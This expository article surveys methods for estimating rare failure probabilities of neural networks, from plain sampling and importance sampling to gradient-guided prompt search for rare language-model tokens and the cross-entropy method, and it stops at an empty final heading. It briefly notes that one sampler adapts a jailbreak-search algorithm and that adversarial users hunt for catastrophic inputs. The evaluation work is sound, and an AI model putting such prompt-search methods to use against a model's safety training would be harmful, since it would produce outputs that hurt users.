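# Estimating rare failures of neural networks with importance sampling, splitting, the cross-entropy method and control variates

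## Why plain sampling fails for small probabilities

Rare-event simulation is the branch of statistics that estimates very small probabilities by running a model of a system many times. Engineers use it for systems that rarely fail, such as a bridge in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017) note in *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency* that regulations may require a commuter aircraft to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure on an average flight of about eight hours. Checking this directly would take several billion test flights, which is not feasible.

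Since at least 2018, researchers have applied the same methods to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical parameters fitted to data. A network may fail so rarely that testers never see a failure, yet still fail every day once enough people use it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for language models, the networks behind chatbots. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries a day produce one harmful answer a day on average. Users send these models billions of queries a day.

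The obvious way to estimate the probability of failure is plain sampling, also called crude or standard Monte Carlo, which means running the system n times on random cases, counting the failures and dividing by n. Importance sampling, splitting, the cross-entropy method and control variates all exist because plain sampling takes too many runs when failures are rare.

### The probability in question

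We start with a network, a target distribution over inputs or outputs, and a yes-or-no test for whether a given case is a failure. We want to estimate p, the probability that a random case from the target distribution is a failure.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) set the problem up this way for image classifiers and similar networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. In one example, a network steers an unmanned aircraft clear of a second aircraft, and a failure is a steering decision that breaks a safety property. In another, the network classifies a picture. The target distribution is uniform over all slightly altered versions of that picture, and a failure is an alteration that changes the label.

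The older approach to such networks, formal verification, is an attempt to prove that no failing input exists. Webb and colleagues object that such a proof is infeasible for networks of practical size, and that a single counterexample settles the question without showing how fragile the network is. A classifier fails verification whether it mislabels one altered picture in ten or one in a trillion. A manufacturer with some acceptable level of risk would want to know which, since the two failure probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred billion.

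### Random inputs and random outputs

In both of those examples the network is deterministic, so the same picture always gets the same label and only the input is random. A language model's output can also be random. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and at temperature 1 it samples a token using the probabilities implied by the logits.

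Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, keep the temperature at 0 and randomise the prompt. In one of their input distributions, each prompt is "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. The model "fails" when its next token is a particular token picked in advance. This token need not be harmful. It stands in for a harmful output, with the advantage that a program can check for it without error.

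Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt, set the temperature to 1 and measure how often the model's answer is harmful. Their failure test is a judge, a classifier or model that decides whether an output is a failure. It gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. They tested 313 harmful requests without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

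A model can pass a test on every prompt in a set and still have a non-zero failure probability on most of them. Nor can we infer from an estimate for one prompt, however precise, how often users will send prompts with a higher failure probability. For a deployed model that samples its answers, the overall failure probability is the average of the per-prompt probabilities over the prompts users send. A published value of p means little unless the reader knows which of these quantities it refers to.

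### The error of a plain estimate

Score each trial 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average score is p. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of that, and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

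relative error = √((1 − p) / (pn))

The error should be measured relative to p, because an error of 0.001 is small when p is a half but a thousand times p when p is a millionth. For small p, the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n trials. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures, however rare they are, so rarer failures require more trials. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, put the required number of trials at 1/(pδ²) for a relative error of δ. Because δ is squared, a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundredfold increase in trials, as Kahn and Mann (1957) observed in *Monte Carlo*.

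Published figures for the number of runs needed differ partly because researchers define relative error differently. Barton and colleagues calculate that an event of probability 10⁻⁸ needs about 40 billion runs for 10% relative error, while the formula above gives 10 billion. They measure relative error by the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard deviations, so the number of runs rises by a factor of 1.96², or nearly 4.

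An example small enough to check by hand will be useful for comparing the methods. Let Z be a standard normal variable, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and say that the system fails when Z exceeds 4. The exact probability is 3.17 in 100,000. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with 10% relative error. Moving the threshold shows how quickly the cost climbs:

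| Failure when Z exceeds | Probability | Plain samples for 10% relative error | Chance that 10,000 samples contain no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 74,000 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 73% |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 349 million | 99.7% |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 101 billion | 99.999% |

Drawing a normal variable takes almost no time, so for Z itself even the last row is feasible, though tedious. If each trial were a simulated drive or a page of generated text that took one second, the trials in the row for 4 would take about five weeks, and those in the row for 6 would take more than 3,000 years.

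Wu and Hilton used plain sampling on this scale to get true values against which to test faster methods. They ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight input distributions on each of three models, or roughly 100 billion runs in total. This was feasible because the models were tiny, with one, two and four layers. They then studied tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The "true" values are very accurate near 10⁻⁵, where about 43,000 hits are expected. Near 10⁻⁹ the expected number falls to about four, which by the formula above gives a relative error of nearly 50%.

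Plain sampling does have one major advantage, which is that its error depends only on p and n. Beck and Zuev stress that neither the number of random dimensions nor the shape of the failure region (the set of cases that count as failures) affects the error, and that the region could even be a fractal. The faster methods lose this advantage in exchange for their speed.

### What a clean record proves

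With too few trials, plain sampling usually gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton point out that this result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. An estimate of zero also has a relative error of 100%, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) explains that it therefore falls outside any narrower relative tolerance.

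A run without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. Any larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to n above 30.

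Ten thousand harmless answers to a prompt are consistent with a failure probability as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 harmful answers if users sent that prompt a million times. Lowering the bound to the aircraft standard of one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. When no trial fails, the bound depends only on the number of trials, so 10,000 trials will nearly always give the same bound for a perfect system as for one that fails once in a million trials.

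### Better estimates from the same number of trials

Variance reduction is the general name for methods that avoid the need for so many samples. Kahn and Marshall (1953) described the aim in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* as getting the same accuracy from fewer samples, or more accuracy for the same money.

Kahn and Mann use two dice to show how calculating part of a result exactly, where possible, can reduce the variance of an estimate. The task is to estimate the probability of throwing a total of three, which is 1/18. Plain sampling means throwing both dice and counting how often they total three. But once the first die has landed, the chance of a total of three is 1/6 if it shows a one or a two, and zero otherwise. One can therefore throw only the first die and record 1/6 or 0. The average is still exactly 1/18, but the variance of a single trial falls from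 17/324 to 2/324, a factor of 8.5, and each trial needs half as many throws.

Both versions of the dice game are unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs. But an unbiased method can still give poor estimates in every run. In the normal example with 1,000 plain samples, about 97% of runs return zero, and the other 3% return 0.001 or more, which is at least 30 times too high. A tester usually has one run, so the spread of the estimate matters at least as much as its average. Computing time matters too, since a method that cuts the variance by a factor of ten but takes twenty times as long per sample is less efficient overall. Barton and colleagues therefore compare unbiased estimators by computing time multiplied by variance.

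A stricter standard is bounded relative error, which applies to a family of problems with increasingly rare failures, such as Z exceeding 4, then 5, then 6. An estimator meets it if its relative error, for a fixed number of samples, stays below a single limit across the whole family. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) uses this criterion for power networks, and *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) applies it to neural networks by raising the threshold that the network's output must exceed. Plain sampling fails the standard because its relative error is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks. A method that meets the standard needs roughly the same number of samples for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-a-thousand event, though it may need a great many for both because the limit can be high.

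### Shields, computers and bridges

These ideas come from nuclear physics. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was trying to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. A simulated particle enters on one side and bounces from atom to atom until the shield absorbs it, reflects it or lets it through. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Kahn (1948) was already weighing many particle histories that took little computation against fewer elaborate ones. For a good shield the chance of penetration lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰, so almost none of the particles in a plain simulation get through.

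Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the modern formula in a report that Kahn wrote in June 1949. A week later, Gerald Goertzel described the same idea as "quota sampling", but the name was soon dropped because statisticians already used it for something else. That summer, Kahn and Theodore Harris presented a paper on particle transmission at a symposium in Los Angeles, which was published in 1951. In it they cover both importance sampling and splitting, and credit splitting to John von Neumann.

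In 1957, Kahn and Mann reported that single techniques had cut the effective variance by factors of 10,000 to 1,000,000 in physics and engineering problems. In operations research problems, such as bombing campaigns and queues, the usual factor was between 2 and 100. They attributed the largest gains to "exploiting specific details of the problem" rather than to general recipes. Such gains may be hard to reproduce with neural networks. Kahn knew that forward collisions, small energy losses and long jumps ahead help a particle through a shield, but nobody has a comparable list of what leads a large language model to a harmful answer.

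Engineers in several fields adopted importance sampling and splitting. In the 1980s, IBM built fault-tolerant computers for banks and delivery companies. These computers had to be out of service less than a millionth of the time, and IBM's researchers added importance sampling to the software that predicted their reliability. As part of this line of research, Perwez Shahabuddin proved in 1994 that one importance sampling scheme has bounded relative error. Telecommunications engineers took up splitting in the early 1990s, calling it RESTART. Structural engineers took it up in 2001, calling it subset simulation, for problems such as estimating the probability that a bridge fails in an earthquake. Webb and colleagues took their splitting method for neural networks from this literature.

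### What the faster methods assume

Plain sampling makes few assumptions. The tester must be able to draw cases from the right distribution, the failure test must be correct, and the system tested must be the one in use. The faster methods make the same assumptions and add others.

- The target distribution is fixed and known. Webb and colleagues can write theirs down because they choose it. Wu and Hilton draw every token of a prompt independently, which no user does.
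- The tester can compute a weight or has a useful score. Importance sampling draws from a proposal, a different distribution that makes failures common, and corrects each sample by a weight, its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Splitting needs a score that tells how close a sample is to failure.
- The samples reach every part of the failure region. For importance sampling, Beck and Zuev require that the proposal can generate every failure that the target distribution can. In a finite run, a part that the proposal could reach but hardly ever does is as good as missing.
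- The weights have moderate variance. Otherwise a handful of samples decides the whole estimate, and this becomes harder to avoid as the number of random dimensions grows.
- The failure test is correct. The Alignment Research Center, the research group behind Wu and Hilton's work, builds its essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* around a "catastrophe detector" with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and concedes that it does not know how to construct one.
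- The system stays the same, and so do the people using it. The same essay warns of users who hunt for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the testers had. For them, a probability measured on ordinary prompts is the wrong number.

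## Importance sampling and the search for rare inputs

In importance sampling, the weights correct exactly for drawing cases from the proposal instead of the target distribution. Let P(x) be the probability of case x under the target distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, and let F(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. Then

p = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · F(x)

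The second sum multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which makes it an average over the proposal. A tester can therefore draw n cases from Q, record the weight P(x)/Q(x) for each failure and 0 for each harmless case, and take the mean. For continuous inputs, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums.

The division is defined only where Q(x) is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every failure that the target distribution can. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states the same condition for randomly generated text. The proposal can leave out harmless cases, but if it leaves out some failures, the estimate converges to the probability of the remaining failures, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the error.

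### The normal example again

Suppose failure occurs when a standard normal variable Z exceeds 4. One possible proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4, so that half of all draws are failures. The weight of a draw x is the height of the original bell curve at x divided by the height of the shifted one, which simplifies to exp(8 − 4x). A draw of exactly 4 gets a weight of about 0.000335, and a draw of 5 gets about 0.000006. Draws far past the threshold get very little weight because Z rarely takes such large values.

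The variance of one recorded value is its mean square minus p². The mean square works out at e¹⁶ times the probability that Z exceeds 8, or 5.53 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5.5 times p². The relative variance (the variance divided by p²) is therefore 4.5 per sample, against about 31,600 for plain sampling. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01 for the final average, so about 450 samples replace 3.2 million. The advantage grows as failures become rarer:

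| Failure when Z exceeds | Plain samples for 10% relative error | Samples from a normal centred on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 5 | 349 million | 570 |
| 6 | 101 billion | 690 |

A proposal that produces more failures can give a worse estimate. If the threshold stays at 4 and the proposal is centred at 8, nearly every draw is a failure. However, the draws just above 4, which make up most of the true probability, are rare and carry large weights. The relative variance rises to about 11,000, and the tester needs 1.1 million samples.

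### The ideal proposal and the effective sample size

The best possible proposal is the target distribution conditioned on failure, Q(x) = P(x)F(x)/p. Every draw from it is a failure with a weight of exactly p, so the variance is zero and a single sample gives the answer. However, computing the weights requires knowing p, the quantity being estimated. The ideal proposal is still useful as something to approximate. The cross-entropy method, for instance, searches a chosen family of distributions for the member closest to it.

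The effective sample size is a common measure of how far a run fell short of the ideal. It is the square of the failing samples' total weight, divided by the sum of their squared weights. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of failures. If three failures have weights of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1, it is 1.04, because the third contributes nearly all of the estimate.

The squared relative error is roughly 1/(effective sample size) − 1/n. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so the effective sample size is the number of failures seen, and the rule that 10% relative error takes about 100 failures is a special case. In the normal example, 450 draws give about 225 failures with an effective sample size of about 82, and 1/82 − 1/450 is about 0.01, which matches a relative error of 10%.

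The effective sample size can be misleading because it depends only on the samples that were drawn. Suppose that the system also fails when Z is below −4, which doubles the true probability. A normal proposal centred at 4 meets the support condition, because its density is positive everywhere, but it produces a value below −4 only about six times in 10¹⁶ draws. In practice, every run will return half the true probability, and the effective sample size will give no sign of the error. If the second part of the failure region is known, one can centre half of the draws at 4 and the other half at −4, and compute the weights under this mixture. The relative variance is then 4.5 again, so the same 450 samples are enough for both parts.

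### Finding the most likely failures of a network

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao use exact optimization to find the parts of the failure region, which is the set of inputs whose output is at or above some threshold. Their method covers random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Both kinds of predictor are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into pieces on which the output is a linear function of the input. The inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution or a mixture of normals.

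For a normal distribution, the most likely failure is the failing input nearest the centre, with distance measured in standard deviations. Call this point a and centre the proposal on it. If the original centre is at zero and every dimension has unit variance, the weight of an input x is

exp(−|a|²/2 − a·(x − a))

The point a is called a dominating point if the whole failure region lies on the far side of the flat surface that passes through a at right angles to the line from the centre to a. Then a·(x − a) is never negative for a failure x, so no failure has a weight above exp(−|a|²/2). A failure on the near side can have an enormous weight. In the two-sided normal example, a draw of −4 from the proposal centred at 4 would have a weight of about 26 billion.

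A convex failure region has one dominating point, but the failure region of a network may need many. Bai and colleagues collect them one at a time:

1. Find the failing input nearest the centre.
2. Set aside everything on the far side of the surface through that point, because a proposal centred there covers it.
3. Find the nearest failing input among those that remain, and repeat until there are none.
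4. Draw the samples from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point found.

Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, each unit has a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and indicates whether the unit is off or on. Once these variables are fixed, the rest of the problem is linear apart from the distance. For a forest, similar variables indicate which side of each split the input falls on. The number of variables grows in proportion to the size of the predictor, but the time to solve the program can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. If the solver finishes, the tester can be certain that no part of the failure region is missing.

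Bai and colleagues prove that their estimator is asymptotically optimal. As the threshold rises, the failure probability p falls exponentially, while the estimator's mean square divided by p² grows no faster than some power of the threshold. This is weaker than bounded relative error. In the normal example, the number of samples in the table keeps growing roughly in proportion to the threshold, whereas with bounded relative error it would level off.

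Their proof also contains a bound for any particular threshold. With r dominating points, the nearest at distance d, the mean square divided by p² is at most r·exp(−d²/2)/p. For Z above 4, this bound is 10.6, about twice the true value of 5.5. The factor r makes the bound larger for complicated failure regions, because a proposal that divides its draws among hundreds of points sends few to each.

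Their first experiments used predictors with two inputs, so that the failure region could be plotted. They compared their proposal with one that draws uniformly from a square containing the failures, using 50,000 samples for each. In a problem with a single dominating point, they made failures rarer by shrinking the spread of the inputs. For a random forest, the relative error of their method roughly doubled, while that of uniform sampling rose eightfold. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the increases were about fourfold and elevenfold, respectively. In a second problem, the failure region had two separate parts, and the search found a dominating point in each. The relative error of uniform sampling was about twice theirs when failures were least rare and five to six times theirs when they were rarest.

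The more realistic test uses data from a telescope that detects gamma rays. Each image has ten numerical features, and the predictor must tell gamma rays from cosmic rays. Bai and colleagues took an image that both a forest of ten trees and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units classified correctly, added normal noise to its features, and estimated how often the label changed. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network, even though the network had only 40 hidden units and the search covered failures around a single image. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were tight at every noise level. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence of accuracy, but the intervals could be tight even if the search had missed some dominating points, so accuracy depends on how complete the search was.

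### Searching for rare prompts

A prompt is a string of separate tokens, so it has no normal distribution and no nearest failing point in the sense above. Even a small transformer, the standard type of language model, has far more units than the telescope network. Instead of searching exactly, Wu and Hilton therefore used gradients to steer their samples towards failures.

The Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, lists some of the eight input distributions. Besides the screamed capitals, they include random hexadecimal characters, jumbled Python code ending in a colon, and jumbled English words. For each distribution and each of the three models, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which makes 6,144 estimation problems. On each problem, a method could use the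 computing time of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that many plain samples, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has about an even chance of appearing at least once, and a token with probability 10⁻⁹ has about a one in 15,000 chance.

Their simpler sampler is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS. It relies on the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the prompt. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, the gradient gives a rough prediction of how the logit would change if that token stood in that position. ITGIS works as follows:

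1. Average these predictions over many prompts from the current proposal. The average for a token at a position is its score there.
2. Multiply the token's original probability at that position by exp(score/T), where T is a tuning constant, and rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1. This is the new proposal.
3. Update the scores and the proposal together, since each depends on the other.
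4. Draw prompts from the proposal and run the model on them. Whenever the target token comes out, record the weight, which is the product over all positions of the original probability divided by the new one.

The constant T sets how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. If one token's score is 2T higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7. ARC notes that this exponential form maximises the average score minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal departs from the original distribution.

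ITGIS samples each token independently, which is a problem when tokens matter only in combination. ARC gives the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Averaged over the possible values of the other token, no token gives a higher logit than any other, so ITGIS would have no basis for favoring one.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, scores whole prompts instead. Its proposal is the original probability of a prompt multiplied by exp(L/T), where L is the target logit that the model computes for that prompt. Nobody can list these probabilities for all possible prompts, so MHIS reaches the proposal by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits prompts in proportion to a chosen distribution:

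1. Start from a random prompt and pick one position at random.
2. Use the gradient to suggest a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safety training.
3. Run the model on the edited prompt. Accept or reject the edit by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares the two prompts' probabilities under the proposal and corrects for the bias in how the walk suggests edits.
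4. Repeat many times, and combine the weights of the prompts that produce the target token.

The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the unknown constant that makes the proposal's probabilities add up to 1 cancels out. The weights still depend on this constant, which equals the average of exp(L/T) over the original distribution, so the tester has to estimate it from samples too. Successive prompts in the walk also differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps give much less information than a thousand independent draws.

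### Extrapolating from activations

ITGIS and MHIS can give a positive estimate only if they find a prompt that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton compared them with two methods that don't have to find such a prompt. These methods run the model on ordinary random prompts, fit a distribution to its activations, and estimate the rare probability from the tail of that distribution.

Gaussian Logit Difference, or GLD, is the simpler of the two and serves as a baseline. For each prompt it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit. The model outputs the target token when this difference reaches zero. GLD treats the difference as normal, estimates its mean and standard deviation, and computes the chance of reaching zero. If the mean were −20 and the standard deviation 4, zero would lie five standard deviations out and the estimate would be about 3 in 10 million. (Wu and Hilton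 used a slightly different formula that behaves similarly in the tail.)

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's final activation, the vector from which it computes all the logits. QLD first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target token, and splits each sampled activation into a part along that vector's direction and a remainder. Finally, it pairs every first part with every remainder, including remainders from other prompts, and counts the pairs that would produce the target token.

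With n prompts there are n² pairs, so 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion artificial activations, as many as the real samples used to compute the true values. Sorting the parts lets us count the successes without checking every pair. If the target token requires both an unusual first part and an unusual remainder, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the combination will probably not occur in any of the 65,536 prompts, but it will occur many times among the pairs.

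This is valid only if the two parts are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. For example, a variable and its square can be uncorrelated even though the variable determines its square. If unusual first parts tend to occur with unfavourable remainders, QLD will count combinations that no prompt produces.

Wu and Hilton found that both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD barely beat predicting one well-chosen constant for every token. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, although the results varied a good deal between input distributions. ARC attributes the effect of model size to combinations of tokens mattering more in larger models, which makes a linear approximation suit them less well.

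Importance sampling also produces actual failing prompts, which developers can use for training. But ARC concedes that a single bad token is an unrealistic target, since a filter could block it. ARC is worried about behaviour that would unfold over long stretches of text or in actions in the outside world.

### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

The ranking of the four methods depends on the error metric. Squared error is unsuitable when the true probabilities span four orders of magnitude, because the largest ones determine most of the total, and estimating zero for a one-in-a-billion event would add almost nothing to it.

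Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio R of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = R − ln R − 1

A correct estimate has R = 1 and a loss of zero. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a safety test where underestimates are more dangerous. A footnote in ARC's post inverts the ratio, which would penalize overestimates more. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so the estimate that minimizes the expected loss is the expected value of the true quantity.

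This loss becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance samplers return zero whenever they find no failing prompt. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it, where a positive b turns every zero into a small positive number. They chose a, b and c separately for each method, distribution and model to minimize the loss, leaving out one token at a time so that no token's true value affected its own correction.

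Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this calibration requires the true probabilities, which a real tester does not have. Calibration also means that a method whose estimates are always a hundred times too high would get a perfect score, because setting *a* to 0.01 corrects them all. Wu and Hilton's scores therefore measure how much information a method's estimates hold about which tokens are rarer, but not how far off a tester would be if they took those estimates at face value.

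As a replacement, Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which needs the true values only to grade the estimates and not to alter them. For a true probability p and an estimate e it is

loss = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ |t − p| (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with the integral running between e and p

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability t that lies between the estimate and the truth. The three constants do different jobs:

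- α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high, and larger values punish underestimates more. With α at 2 and the other two constants at zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.
- ε is a very small number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.
- γ gives extra importance to the rarest events. At 0 there is none, and at 1 an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

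Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for neutral comparisons. For an audit of catastrophic risks, where false alarms matter much less than misses, they suggest an α between 3 and 6 and a γ between 1 and 2.

They then ran the samplers and QLD again on Wu and Hilton's benchmark and scored the raw estimates. These are the average losses with α = 1.5 and γ = 0, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
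|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |

The order of the two samplers agrees with Wu and Hilton: ITGIS is ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. But QLD, which had lost to both, now beats both at every size. Looking at the eight distributions separately, QLD has the lowest loss of the three in 22 of the 24 combinations of distribution and model. With α = 2 its lead is much larger. On the one-layer model the average loss is about 8 for QLD and 84,000 for ITGIS. (A splitting method that Parulekar and Liu introduce in the same paper does better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models when α is 1.5.)

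The size of these gaps comes mainly from estimates of zero. With the ε used for the table, the loss is about 3 for an estimate ten times too high or too low. For an estimate of zero, it is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, 330 if it is 10⁻⁷ and 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. A sampler can therefore have an average loss in the hundreds without being far off on most tokens, if it returns zero on a fair number of them. The loss from a zero also depends on the choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu tried values of ε across four orders of magnitude and found that the samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew. At the largest values, how the samplers compared with the methods that never return zero also changed.

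A bug fix also contributed to the reversal. Parulekar and Liu found that the public code for QLD had been rejecting valid solutions close to the edge of the region where the target token has the highest logit. Fixing the bug improved QLD's results, so it was partly responsible for the method's original defeat. How much it contributed is unclear, because the scores in the table reflect both the fix and the new scoring.

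QLD's estimates are still far from accurate and tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the independence assumption, since the activations contain extreme values whose influence can survive whitening. A tester who wants a cautious estimate may accept this bias. QLD is also fast. On the two-layer model, once the shared activations were in memory, an estimate took about 1.3 seconds, compared with 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. But QLD gives the tester no failing prompt to check, and a tester who has only its estimate cannot tell whether it is twice or a thousand times too high.

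### Attempts to speed up the search

MHIS is slow because every proposed edit requires a full run of the model and a gradient calculation, even if the walk then rejects it. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop poster by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, adds a quick gradient-based test that discards unpromising edits before the model runs on them. On a sample of 350 true values, the test cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with similar accuracy. It also saved time on the two- and four-layer models.

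That saving is small compared with what rare tokens require, because the estimates are no more accurate than before. Cao and colleagues also tried both versions of MHIS on GPT-2, a larger language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and both gave estimates far below the true values. They suspect that, for probabilities near 10⁻⁹ and with the same limit of 2¹⁶ model calls, the walk rarely enters the failure region and the effective sample size is tiny. If they are right, a faster walk will help only if it also reaches failing prompts more often.

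## The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method runs the system on a batch of samples, keeps those that failed or came closest to failing, and fits the next proposal to them. It needs neither the exact solver that Bai and colleagues used to place their proposal nor the model gradients that Wu and Hilton used, so it suits systems that a tester can run but not inspect. Reuven Rubinstein developed it in the late 1990s from an earlier scheme that minimized the variance of the estimate directly, as de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) explain in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*.

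### Fitting a proposal to failures

The tester first chooses a family of proposals Q(x; v), where v stands for the adjustable parameters. The family could be all normal distributions with a given spread, or a handful of altered copies of a language model. The aim is to find the member closest to the ideal proposal, Q\*(x) = P(x)F(x)/p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ Q\*(x) ln [Q\*(x) / Q(x; v)] = Σ Q\*(x) ln Q\*(x) − Σ Q\*(x) ln Q(x; v)

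Only the last sum depends on v, so minimizing D means maximizing that sum, which equals

(1/p) Σ P(x) F(x) ln Q(x; v)

The unknown p is now just a constant factor, and it has no effect on which v is best. This removes the obstacle that made the ideal proposal unusable. We can estimate the sum from samples x₁, …, xₙ drawn from any earlier proposal, where wᵢ is the weight of xᵢ. The best v is then the one that maximizes

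Σ wᵢ F(xᵢ) ln Q(xᵢ; v)

This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to data, applied to the failing samples with each counted in proportion to its weight. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) show in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that the solution is a simple formula for common families of distributions. If the proposal is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the new mean is the weighted average of the failing samples. If an input takes one of a fixed list of values, the new probability of each value is its share of the failing samples' total weight.

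### When no early sample fails

When failures are rare, the first batch will usually contain none, so every term in the sum is zero and there is nothing to fit. The usual solution requires a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure, with failure defined as a score above some threshold:

1. Draw a batch from the current proposal, which at the start is the target distribution.
2. Sort the batch by score and set a level that the top tenth of the samples reach. If this level is past the failure threshold, use the threshold instead.
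3. Fit a new proposal to the samples at or above the level. Their weights still compare the current proposal with the target distribution.
4. Repeat until the level equals the failure threshold.
5. Draw a fresh and usually much larger sample from the last proposal, and compute the importance sampling estimate from it.

According to Kroese's *Cross-Entropy Method*, it is typical to keep 1% to 10% of each batch, with perhaps 1,000 samples per batch and 100,000 for the final estimate. If the proposal fits poorly, the final estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as the proposal can produce every failure.

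In an example by de Boer and colleagues, five roads with random travel times connect two points, and a failure occurs when the shortest route takes longer than 2. The probability of failure is about 1.3 in 100,000. Using five batches of 1,000 samples, and without prior information about which roads mattered, the cross-entropy method raised the mean travel times of two roads from 0.25 and 0.4 to 1.69 and 1.90 but left a third road's mean almost unchanged at 0.13. The final 100,000 samples gave a relative error of 3% in three seconds. Plain sampling needed 100 million samples and nearly two hours for the same precision.

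### The normal example, round by round

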